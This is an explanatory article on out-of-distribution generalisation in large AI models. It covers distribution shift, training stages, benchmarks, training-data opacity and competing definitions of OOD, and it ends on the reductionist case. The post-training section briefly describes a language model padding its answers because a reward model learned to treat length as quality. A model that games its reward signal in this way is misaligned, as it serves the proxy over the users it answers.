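# Out-of-distribution generalisation in large AI models: where the boundary lies and why it matters for AI progress

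## Training data, test data and the assumption that they match

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on inputs unlike those in its training data. Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. The distribution of a data source is the probability of each possible input, or of each input together with its answer. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. People also use the terms loosely, calling an input ID if it resembles the training data and OOD if it doesn't.

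The problem is older than language models. It arises when a hospital buys a diagnostic model developed on another hospital's patients, or when a carmaker takes a vision system to a country with more snow. The engineers there know roughly what the training data contained, so they can say what is new. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from much of the public internet and then from large sets of tasks made for training, so it is hard to say which inputs are unlike anything they have seen. This matters for forecasts of AI progress because a high test score may reflect a general skill or familiarity with that kind of question, and the two explanations lead to different expectations about tasks nobody has tried yet.

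### What a test score estimates

Take a spam filter. The input $x$ is an email, the answer $y$ is "spam" or "not spam", and the model $f$ maps one to the other. A loss function $L$ puts a number on each mistake, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Emails with their correct labels arrive from some distribution $P$, and the filter's user cares about the expected loss over that whole distribution, the true risk:

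$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

With this loss, the true risk is simply the share of emails that the filter gets wrong in the long run. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) locates the difficulty of learning in exactly that fact. What the developer does have is a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled emails, and the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

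$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the lowest $\hat R_S$ from some family of functions. The hope that this function will also have a low $R_P$ rests on the assumption that the examples in $S$ and all future emails are independent draws from the same $P$. Under that assumption, the average loss of any fixed rule on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its true risk, provided that nobody used $S$ to choose the rule. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a new email is then no different from those in the sample, and could just as well have been drawn in place of one of them.

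The proviso matters because training does use $S$ to choose the rule. A filter could memorise every training email with its label and answer "not spam" to everything else. Its empirical risk would be zero, but it would miss all spam outside the training set. Developers therefore set aside a second sample $T$, the test set, which they don't use in training, and report the average loss on it.

Now let the test items come from a distribution $Q$ that may or may not be $P$. The test score estimates $R_Q(f)$, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits that into two parts:

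$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

The extra term $\Delta$ measures the effect of moving from one distribution to the other. If $Q = P$, it is zero, and the test score is an unbiased estimate of the risk on data like the training data. If $Q$ differs from $P$, a larger test set reduces the sampling error but not $\Delta$. For a model that is right 80% of the time, going from 100 test items to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 4 percentage points to 0.4. $\Delta$ can be large, and *The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the example of a language model trained on the Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter.

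However, $\Delta$ can be close to zero, and on an easier set of questions it is negative. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the problem when it says that a model fitted by empirical risk minimisation will perform poorly once the two distributions differ. When the matching assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the model may still perform well, so its performance has to be measured.

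### How the two distributions can differ

The usual way to sort the differences is to factor the joint probability of inputs and answers, which one can do in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs sitting on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

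In label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, flu is common in winter and rare in summer, but its symptoms are the same in both seasons. Suppose nine in ten patients with flu have a fever, as do one in ten patients without it. In a winter clinic where half the patients have flu, a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.9. In summer, when one patient in twenty has flu, that probability falls to 0.32. A model trained on the winter patients will therefore overdiagnose flu in summer.

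In concept shift the rule $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes. Parliament passes a new tax law, and the same income now goes with a different tax bill. (Usage is untidy here. Tamang and colleagues put this kind under "semantic shift", together with the arrival of classes absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Zhao uses "semantic shift" for something else, a change in some hidden circumstance while the underlying task stays the same.)

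Covariate shift is often serious, even though the right answer for each input stays the same. A toy model of Zhao's shows why. Each input has a core feature, which determines the answer everywhere, and a shortcut feature, which agrees with the answer at a rate that depends on where the data come from. Suppose the core feature is an animal's shape, the shortcut is the background, and the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training photos. A model that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of those photos, but it is wrong on 90% of photos in a collection where the background agrees with the label only 10% of the time. If the rate is 95% in every source of training photos, the data don't show that the background is the unreliable cue.

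Training data alone cannot guarantee correct answers on inputs that never appear in training. Suppose a region $A$ of inputs has probability zero in training and a positive probability in use. Imagine two worlds where the correct answers are the same outside $A$ and opposite inside it. The training data are identical in both, so a learner will arrive at the same model, and that model will be wrong about $A$ in at least one of them. More data from outside $A$ would not change this. Success inside $A$ always depends on some link between $A$ and the other inputs, such as a rule of addition that holds for long numbers as well as short ones, and on the learner having found that link rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

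Theorists have made such links precise for simple cases. Zhao sets out a bound by Ben-David and collaborators for a classifier $h$ with two possible answers, where $\epsilon_S$ is its error rate on the source (training) distribution and $\epsilon_T$ its error rate on the target:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(P,Q) + \lambda^*$$

Here $d$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ, counting only differences that classifiers of the kind in question can detect, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest combined error that a single such classifier can achieve on source and target. If no single classifier does well on both, $\lambda^*$ is large, and making the inputs look alike does not reduce it. The bound is informative when someone can sample from both distributions and has reason to think $\lambda^*$ is small. For a large language model, outsiders usually cannot sample from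 both.

OOD generalisation means doing well on unfamiliar inputs, whereas OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution, so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person. A simple detector flags an input when the model gives its top answer a low probability. Detection is the right goal for the fox, because a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label to give it. The dog in the raincoat does have a correct label, so the system needs to generalise, and refusing to answer would be cautious and unhelpful. Disagreements about large models are mostly about generalisation.

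### How a large language model gets its training data

In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI divides the work into preparing data, pre-training and post-training, with further improvement after release.

Pretraining is empirical risk minimisation with the developer's vast text collection as $S$. The model learns to predict each token, which is a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. So $x$ is the preceding text, $y$ is the next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to $y$.

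In post-training, developers first train the model on curated examples of instructions with good answers. They then use preference data, in which people or other models mark which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In the classical version of this stage, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhao points out that this creates a distribution shift within training, because the reward model learned from answers by an earlier version of the language model, and the improved version writes different ones. If raters tended to prefer longer answers because short ones left out caveats, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model may then pad its answers. Developers penalise drift from the earlier version partly to keep answers similar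 to those the reward model learned from.

More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training reinforces the successful attempts. The supply of such tasks can grow as long as people or programs can write new ones and checkers for them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that this kind of data generation has shifted attention away from pretraining on internet data.

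When a model is trained in several stages, it is no longer obvious which distribution $P$ refers to. The pretraining text has its own distribution, and so does each set of post-training tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are part of the data, so the distribution changes as the model changes. An exam problem may be rare in the pretraining text but typical of the RLVR tasks.

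Outsiders could still try to work out what a model has seen if they had its training data, but mostly they don't have it. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The two averages are not quite comparable, because this edition changed the indicators and added companies. But companies also tended to score poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, according to the project's website, so the new indicators don't explain the opacity about data.

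The European Union's AI Act now obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported finding no such summary from any leading developer. Some small open-source projects had published one, including the Swiss model Apertus. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and that month sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published nothing adequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

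OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which covers the company's flagship model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top range on the form, and names broad kinds of content such as web pages, reference works, source code and synthetic data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings under California's own disclosure law as similarly general. Nobody can tell from documents like these whether a given test question, or a close variant of it, was in the training data.

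### Benchmarks and held-out items

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare models. A held-out item is a test item that the developer keeps out of the training data.

In the classical setup, a researcher splits one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, often with a third part, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model. The random split makes the matching assumption true for that dataset. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the practice built on this the train-test paradigm and describes it as a variant of trial and error. The test set gives an unbiased estimate of performance if nobody used it to choose the model, but researchers try one idea, see the test score, and try another. If a thousand models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will probably get 65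 or more right, and if only that result is published, it looks like progress. According to the textbook, this kind of training on the test data often goes unnoticed until somebody collects a new test sample.

Benchmarks for language models depart further from the classical arrangement, because the training and test data usually don't come from a common pile. The benchmark's designers write or gather the questions, which fixes $Q$, while the developer assembles the training data separately and in private. Both halves of the assumption are then open to doubt. The questions may come from a different distribution than anything in training, so that the score reflects $\Delta$ as well as ordinary error. Or they may not be independent of the training data, because copies or near-copies were on the web or in a post-training set, inflating the score. Both problems can occur in the same benchmark,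 affecting different questions. Someone who describes a benchmark as "held out" may never have seen the training data it was supposedly held out from. One of Wan and colleagues' indicators was whether a developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. None of the 13 developers did so adequately.

Because so much is hidden, people interpret the same scores in opposite ways. Reductionists believe that language models mostly retrieve and recombine their training data and fail on tasks unlike it, so a good score is mainly evidence of what the data contained. Optimists believe that the models learn general procedures, which apply to a wider range of tasks as training increases. Others think the question matters less than either side supposes, because if developers can bring most of the tasks people care about into the training data, little of practical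 importance will be left outside it.

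## Definitions of out-of-distribution and where each fails for large models

Strictly speaking, a single question is neither in nor out of distribution for a model, because OOD describes a relation between two distributions. For example, an email reading "See you at noon" could come from a company's mail of 2016 or of 2026. Classifying single inputs requires an added criterion, such as a probability threshold or a distance cut-off, and different choices give different results.

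The strict relation, $Q \neq P$, causes trouble even for whole test sets. Suppose a model trains on an entire encyclopaedia and then takes a test on the articles about France. The test distribution differs from the training distribution, so the test is OOD, although the model has seen every article in it. Pooling has the opposite effect. Take newspaper articles from $P$ and tweets from $Q$, and train on a mixture of the two:

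$$M = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

Hardly anyone would call a new tweet OOD if half the training texts were tweets, but many people would if only one in a billion were. The status doesn't change at any particular share $\alpha$ of tweets. The public internet is a mixture of a great many sources, so a developer can describe almost any test as a component of the training data, while a critic describes the same test as a different distribution.

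Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition by difference for this looseness. They distinguish four kinds of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. The problem is hard to avoid in practice. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, so anyone testing a detector has to pick a second dataset as a proxy for all of them.

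To compare the definitions, suppose that a model's training text contains a million sums of two five-digit numbers, picked at random, along with many shorter sums and no longer ones. The 90,000 five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion ordered pairs, so a randomly chosen test sum such as 48,213 + 36,594 has one chance in 8,100 of being in the text. Thirty-digit numbers form $8.1\times10^{59}$ ordered pairs, and no text could contain more than a negligible share of those.

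### Support and probability

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a positive probability. On the strictest definition for single inputs, $x$ is OOD if it lies outside the support of the training distribution:

$$x \notin \mathrm{supp}(P), \qquad \mathrm{supp}(P) = \{x : p(x) > 0\}$$

This definition picks out the inputs for which the training data alone guarantee nothing. For a language model, however, it is unclear what $P$ is. If $P$ is the collected text itself, then every sentence that nobody has written before is OOD, and a chatbot generalises out of distribution whenever it copes with a new spelling mistake. If $P$ is the process that produced the text, meaning all the people and programs that put things online, then almost any string could have turned up and nothing is OOD. Either way, the definition draws no useful line between the two kinds of sum. On the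 narrow reading, the thirty-digit sum is OOD and so are 8,099 in 8,100 of the five-digit sums. On the wide reading, none of them are. (The narrow reading also treats a training item that poses the same sum in other words, a semantic duplicate, as if it were irrelevant.)

Many people therefore replace "impossible" with "improbable" and call $x$ OOD if

$$p(x) < \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. This captures the idea that an input may be possible in principle and still be so rare that the model had little chance to learn about it. The trouble is that the probability of a text also depends on its length. Suppose that one text in a million is a five-digit sum and one in a trillion is a thirty-digit sum. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a probability of about $10^{-16}$ for a particular five-digit sum and $10^{-72}$ for a particular thirty-digit one. But an ordinary English paragraph of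 500 characters, at the common estimate of one bit per character, has a probability of about $10^{-150}$. Any threshold low enough to admit the paragraph also admits both sums.

The obvious fix is to divide the log probability by the text's length. Both sums then look less typical than the paragraph, as they should, because random digits are harder to predict than English. However, the thirty-digit sum now looks slightly more typical than the five-digit one, because the penalty for being a rare kind of text is averaged over 61 characters instead of 11.

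For inputs such as images or internal representations, which are lists of continuous numbers, $p$ is a density, and there is a further problem. If $z$ is another way of writing $x$, the densities are related by

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dz}\right|$$

so a change of units that stretches some regions more than others can move an input across the threshold. Someone with a very high income may be in a region of low density when the scale is in pounds and in a region of higher density when it is logarithmic.

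Zhang and Wischik note in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection* that classing low-density points as OOD has failed in deep learning, and argue that the principled quantity is a likelihood ratio, $q(x)/p(x)$. The ratio removes both problems, because the stretching factor and the improbability of the particular digits cancel. Suppose $Q$ is a set of arithmetic drills in which every length from one to forty digits is equally common. The ratio is then about 25,000 for any five-digit sum and 25 billion for any thirty-digit one, which matches most people's intuition. But a person who types one question into a chatbot supplies no second distribution, so someone still has to choose both $Q$ and a threshold.

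*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He) compared two detection methods on 14 pairs of English datasets. One used density, the probability that a language model gives to the text, and the other used a classifier's confidence in its answer. Density did better on background shifts, which are roughly changes of style or genre, and worse on semantic shifts, where the meaning relevant to the task changes. Low density may therefore be a more reliable sign that a text is written in an unusual way than that it asks for something new.

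### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. In symbols, for training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$:

$$\mathrm{Hull}(X) = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i = 1\Big\}$$

On this definition, a model interpolates when the new input is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside. With one variable, this matches how scientists ordinarily use the words. An engineer who has measured how far a spring stretches under loads of 1 to 10 kilograms can be fairly confident about how far it will stretch under 5.5 kilograms, but less so under 50, because the spring may break.

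When data have many variables, almost all new points fall outside the convex hull of the training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that even test data from the training distribution require extrapolation in this case, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner ball with 95% of the radius contains only $0.95^{100}$ of the volume, or 0.6%. New points therefore tend to fall near the edge, where the hull doesn't reach. If there are more dimensions than training points, the hull has zero width in some directions, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that computing it is useless in that case.

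The best-known version of the argument is by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As they state it, when $d$ grows large, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 1 if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions, the threshold works out at about $1.1\times10^{13}$, or 11 trillion points.

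This is not what Bárány and Füredi proved. Their threshold, which is close to $2^{d/2}$, is the number of points at which it stops being likely that every point is a corner of the hull. Beyond it, at least one of the trillions of points probably lies inside the hull of the others, but a new point will almost certainly still fall outside. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, set out the results that do answer the question. For a ball, the hull fills most of the volume only when $N$ is around $d^{d/2}$, which is $10^{100}$ for 100 dimensions. For a cube, it takes about $2.14^d$ points, or roughly $10^{33}$. (These are limits for large $d$, so the figures for 100 dimensions are only rough.)

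The correction strengthens the case of Balestriero and his co-authors, since far more data would be needed than they thought. It also matters for language models because some have trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Someone who applied the misstated threshold to a 100-dimensional representation could conclude that today's datasets come close to filling it.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, which represents each picture as 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured what share of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 10 numbers, the share was at least 90% on all three datasets. With 30, it fell to 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR, a set of small photos. Since such networks classify new pictures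 well, the researchers concluded that deployed models are nearly always extrapolating and that extrapolation in this sense tells us little about how well a model will generalise.

One could instead conclude that the hull is the wrong way to define interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, explains why with two artificial neurons that respond to a position on a line, each most strongly at its own preferred position. Suppose the training data consist of two positions. The hull is the stretch of line between them, so every position in between is inside it. Plotting one neuron's activity against the other's turns this stretch into a curve that bends away from the straight segment joining its ends. The hull is now that straight segment, so all the in-between positions are outside it, even though the data haven't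 changed.

Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks, each with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. He then trained an autoencoder to compress those 128 activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and checked whether the original network could still classify images from the reconstruction. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In that compressed space, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

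Balestriero et al. had anticipated part of this objection. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of all the others, and applied eight standard methods for plotting data in two dimensions. None of the plots preserved the information about which points were outside. Compression can therefore make extrapolation look like interpolation. Still, Bonnasse-Gahot's compression kept what the network needed to classify the images, which plotting methods don't guarantee. The two results are compatible because they concern different spaces, and whether an image is inside the hull depends on the choice of coordinates.

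Whether a new sum counts as interpolation depends on the coordinates used to represent it. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, with one number on each axis, the hull of a thousand random five-digit pairs covers about 98% of the square, and the hull of a million covers almost all of it. Nearly every new five-digit sum is then interpolation, while the thirty-digit sum is far outside the hull. If each of the ten digits in a five-digit sum is instead written as ten values, one of them 1 and the rest 0, every sum becomes a corner of a cube in 100 dimensions, and each corner is outside the hull of the others. On this definition, a model trained on all 8.1 billion five-digit sums except one would have to extrapolate to answer the last. Language models read numbers as tokens, often short chunks of digits, which is closer to the second representation than to the first.

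### Distance to the nearest training item

A network could be accurate just outside the hull and inaccurate in a large gap inside it. This suggests measuring the distance to the nearest training item instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be a learned representation, that is, the list of numbers by which some trained network represents $x$. Then $x$ is OOD if

$$\min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert > \tau$$

Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the networks' activities to 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images outside the convex hull of the training images. This let him compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted whether a network would classify a test image correctly, and hull membership added little reliable information. The pattern was stronger in the more accurate networks. Some distance measures gave a different result for a simple type of network on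 CIFAR-10, but those networks performed poorly.

These were small image classifiers, and there is reason to doubt that the result carries over to exact tasks. Two photos that are close together usually show the same kind of object, so a network can do well by giving a new photo the label of its neighbours. But with a million of the five-digit sums in training, the nearest one to a new sum usually differs from it in two or three of the ten digits, and copying its answer would normally be a mistake. Closeness helps only if the model can account for the difference. The same applies to a contract that differs from a familiar one only by the word "not".

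The representation is a problem too. Many OOD detectors use the features of a model trained to tell certain classes apart, or its uncertainty about those classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this has no simple fix, because a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes can't be expected to identify OOD points. The cat-and-dog classifier in the earlier example has learned whatever features separate cats from dogs, and a fox may score on those features just like a dog. The fox's representation would then be close to those of many training images, although none of those images shows a fox.

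A representation that groups texts by topic would put the thirty-digit sum near other addition questions, while one that encodes the digits and their number would put it far from all of them. For a commercial language model, outsiders can't calculate the distance in any representation because they don't have the $x_i$.

### Unseen categories and tasks

The fox suggests a definition that avoids distances altogether: an input is OOD if its correct label never occurred in training. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, write this as

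$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of labels. For an old-fashioned classifier with a fixed list of classes, it works well. Anybody can read the list and see that "fox" is missing.

Lin and colleagues argue that defining out-of-distribution inputs by whether their category was absent from training doesn't work for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. These models learn from huge numbers of images with loosely related text, without a list of classes. Concepts in the text overlap and combine freely, so "fox", "young fox" and "fox asleep in a supermarket" might be one category or three. For closed models, outsiders also can't check whether a category was in the training data. Collecting very rare objects doesn't solve this, because they may well have been in the data and have little to do with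 ordinary use.

Their alternative is to ask whether training has modelled the meaning of something sufficiently. They count an object in a picture as OOD if it has little to do with the main scene, or if it appears in an unusual form. To find such cases, they use other models that score how well an image and a caption match. In theory, the score rises with the pointwise mutual information

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) = \log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

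which is high when image $x$ and caption $c$ occur together more often than they would by chance. An object that several scoring models flag goes into the "hard" set, and one on which they disagree goes into the "simple" set, after a check by people. The resulting benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, mostly about common categories, and the ten vision-language models that they tested did notably worse on it than on in-distribution data.

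It isn't obvious that this measures novelty. The selection favours objects that trained models match poorly to their names, so one would expect other models trained on similar data to have trouble with them as well. A small, half-hidden chair is hard to recognise however many chairs a model has seen. Lin and her co-authors do offer separate evidence, including a finding of negligible overlap in meaning between their data and the training data of open models. But they also describe a trend in the field towards labelling misclassified samples OOD and correctly classified ones ID, and on that usage, "models fail on OOD inputs" is true by definition. (Critics make a similar complaint about claims that language models fail out of distribution.)

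Tasks are as hard to count as categories. If the task is "addition", the model was trained on it, and the five-digit and thirty-digit sums are both ID. If "addition of thirty-digit numbers" is a separate task, the thirty-digit sum is OOD. If "addition with exactly three carries" is also a task, some five-digit sums might be OOD too.

### Recombining known parts

A reader can understand a sentence that nobody has written before because the words and the grammar are familiar. On the corresponding definition, an input is OOD only if one can't build it (or its answer) from parts that occurred in training. Let $C_0$ be the set of those parts and $R$ the set of rules for combining them. Each round of combination adds new items:

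$$C_{k+1} = C_k \cup \{r(u,v) : u,v \in C_k,\ r \in R\}$$

An input is within reach if it belongs to $C_k$ for some $k$.

Column addition fits this definition. Each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 different steps. A million five-digit sums contain five million columns, so each step will have occurred many times. The thirty-digit sum draws on the same 200 steps but has more columns. Both sums are therefore within reach, despite the enormous number of possible pairs. This definition explains better than any other why a child who has learned to add short numbers can go on to add long ones.

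But this definition depends on the rule $R$, and the data don't determine $R$. The short sums fit both "carry on until there are no columns left" and "carry on until there are no columns left, or until you have done five". The definition describes what somebody with the right rule could do, but people disagree about whether a given model has acquired that rule.

It also counts too much as ID. All English prose is a recombination of 26 letters and some punctuation. Every theorem that follows from a set of axioms can be derived by combining the axioms with the rules of inference, including theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for a century. Limiting the number of rounds to $k \le K$ can exclude such cases, but then $K$ is another threshold. With a limit of ten columns, the five-digit sum is ID and the thirty-digit sum is OOD, but with a limit of forty, both are ID.

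### Different stages of training

All the definitions so far refer to "the" training distribution, and a large language model has several. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a definition that takes this into account. Let $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$ be the data distribution of stage $k$, such as pretraining, instruction training or preference training. An input is OOD with respect to stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

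$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

and it is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD with respect to some stage that is relevant to the task.

Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. It may be ID for pretraining, because the web has code in many formats, but OOD for the instruction data, which are much more uniform. If the model then does badly, it has probably failed to follow the instruction despite having the knowledge, and more instruction data would be a better remedy than more code. A definition with only one training distribution would miss this difference between pretraining and instruction data.

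Wang and colleagues also classify stages by how much of their data distribution can be observed. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. The pretraining data of commercial models are often in the last two groups, where outsiders can't apply the formula.

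This definition has the same threshold problem as any other that relies on low probability, and has it at every stage. It is also easy to meet, because an input needs to be OOD for only one relevant stage. Suppose that five-digit sums are common in the pretraining text but absent from the instruction data, and that thirty-digit sums are rare in the pretraining text but the developer adds millions of them in RLVR. Each kind of sum is then ID for one stage and OOD for another. If all the stages are relevant, both kinds are OOD for the model as a whole, even though the developer trained it directly on the thirty-digit sums.

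Wang and her co-authors also claim that no feasible adjustment of a model's parameters will let it do exact multi-digit calculations beyond a modest size, so it should use a calculator instead. They only sketch an argument, drawing on experiments from 2023 and on theoretical limits. The claim also concerns difficulty rather than novelty. A model may make errors in a long calculation even if its training included a great many of the same kind, and may still answer an easy question of a kind it has never seen. Failure on a long sum is therefore weak evidence that the sum was OOD, which also affects experiments on longer arithmetic.

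The table applies the definitions to the two sums, assuming the training text contains the million five-digit sums and none that are longer. The last row also uses the invented RLVR data.

| An input is OOD if it is... | Two five-digit numbers | Two thirty-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| absent from the collected text | OOD, with rare exceptions | OOD |
| impossible for the process behind the text | ID | ID |
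| less probable than an ordinary paragraph | ID | ID |
| less probable per character than an ordinary paragraph | OOD | OOD |
| outside the hull, with numbers as coordinates | ID, with rare exceptions | OOD |
| outside the hull, with digits as switches | OOD, with rare exceptions | OOD |
| far from the nearest item, by topic | ID | ID |
| far from the nearest item, by digits | ID | OOD |
| part of an unseen task, "addition" being one task | ID | ID |
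| part of an unseen task, each length being a task | ID | OOD |
| out of reach by recombination | ID | ID |
| unlikely at some relevant stage | OOD | OOD |

Two people could agree about the training data and every answer the model gives, and still disagree over whether it had generalised out of distribution. Some of the argument between reductionists and optimists is of this kind. An optimist who counts new combinations as OOD will see OOD generalisation throughout results in which a reductionist, who counts them as ID, sees none. The choice of definition doesn't affect whether the model gets the thirty-digit sum right, or how its accuracy changes as the numbers get longer.

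### A matter of degree

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Goel (writing as shash42) suggests treating generalisation as a spectrum of how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, rather than as a yes-or-no question. How well a model does depends on how far a question is from its training data and how much it trained on nearby distributions. Misspelled or newly phrased questions are close to the training data, and models handle them easily. Many coding requests are further away, but models often manage those too, especially when the requests combine distributions the models have seen. Goel thinks the meaning of "generalisation" shifts from one debate to the next because people use the term in a fixed, all-or-nothing way.

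Treating out-of-distribution as a spectrum removes the need for an arbitrary threshold, since one can report accuracy at each distance and let readers draw their own line. But it doesn't specify how to measure distance, and the definitions put inputs in different orders. The thirty-digit sum is further from the training data than the five-digit one by number of digits, equally far by topic, and slightly closer by probability per character. It may be better to think of several spectra, where a task such as diagnosing a rare disease from a blurred scan can be far out on one and close in on another.

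The claim that models fail out of distribution can be meaningful without a sharp line between ID and OOD, although some people argue otherwise. A model might be reliable on questions close to its training data and unreliable on distant ones, with a wide, blurry zone in between. That would be a real limitation wherever one drew the boundary.

The claim only has content, though, if researchers choose the measure of distance before seeing which questions the model gets wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot could do this because he had all the training images and could calculate how far each test image was from the nearest training image. Outsiders testing a commercial language model have to use proxies, such as the length of a sum or how often its type appears in public text, but the developer may have trained on exactly the items that look most remote.

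## The reductionist case: models interpolate among what they have seen

Reductionists think that a language model stores patterns during training and answers a question by blending the closest ones. On this view, the model has no method that would work on questions unlike any of those patterns, even questions a person would find easy.

### Curves, databases and approximate retrieval

Jeremy Howard helped establish the practice of pretraining language models on general text with his ULMFiT system. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), an interview with Tim Scarfe, he gives a mathematical reason for doubting that such models work well beyond their data. A curve fitted to points on a plane stays close to them where there are data, but further out "the curves disappear off into space in wild directions". He thinks a language model does the same in many more dimensions.

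A sine wave with a peak height of 1 shows what he means. One parabola passes through the wave at its start, its peak, and its return to zero after half a cycle. Over that half cycle, the parabola stays within 0.06 of the wave. By the end of the full cycle, the wave is back at zero and the parabola is at −8.

But the argument leaves out the kind of function the learner has found, which determines how it behaves beyond the data. A sine curve fitted to the same half cycle, for example, can stay accurate indefinitely. Knowing that training is curve-fitting doesn't tell us which kind of function a large network finds. A language model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, so it may be able to turn a long sum into a series of familiar column additions.

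Howard also argues from his own experience. He says that several times a day his research takes a model outside its training data, and the model goes from being very clever to not understanding basic facts about the world. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he seems to conclude from the model's failure that he had left the training data.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, said that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained model as a kind of static database, since its parameters don't change after training.

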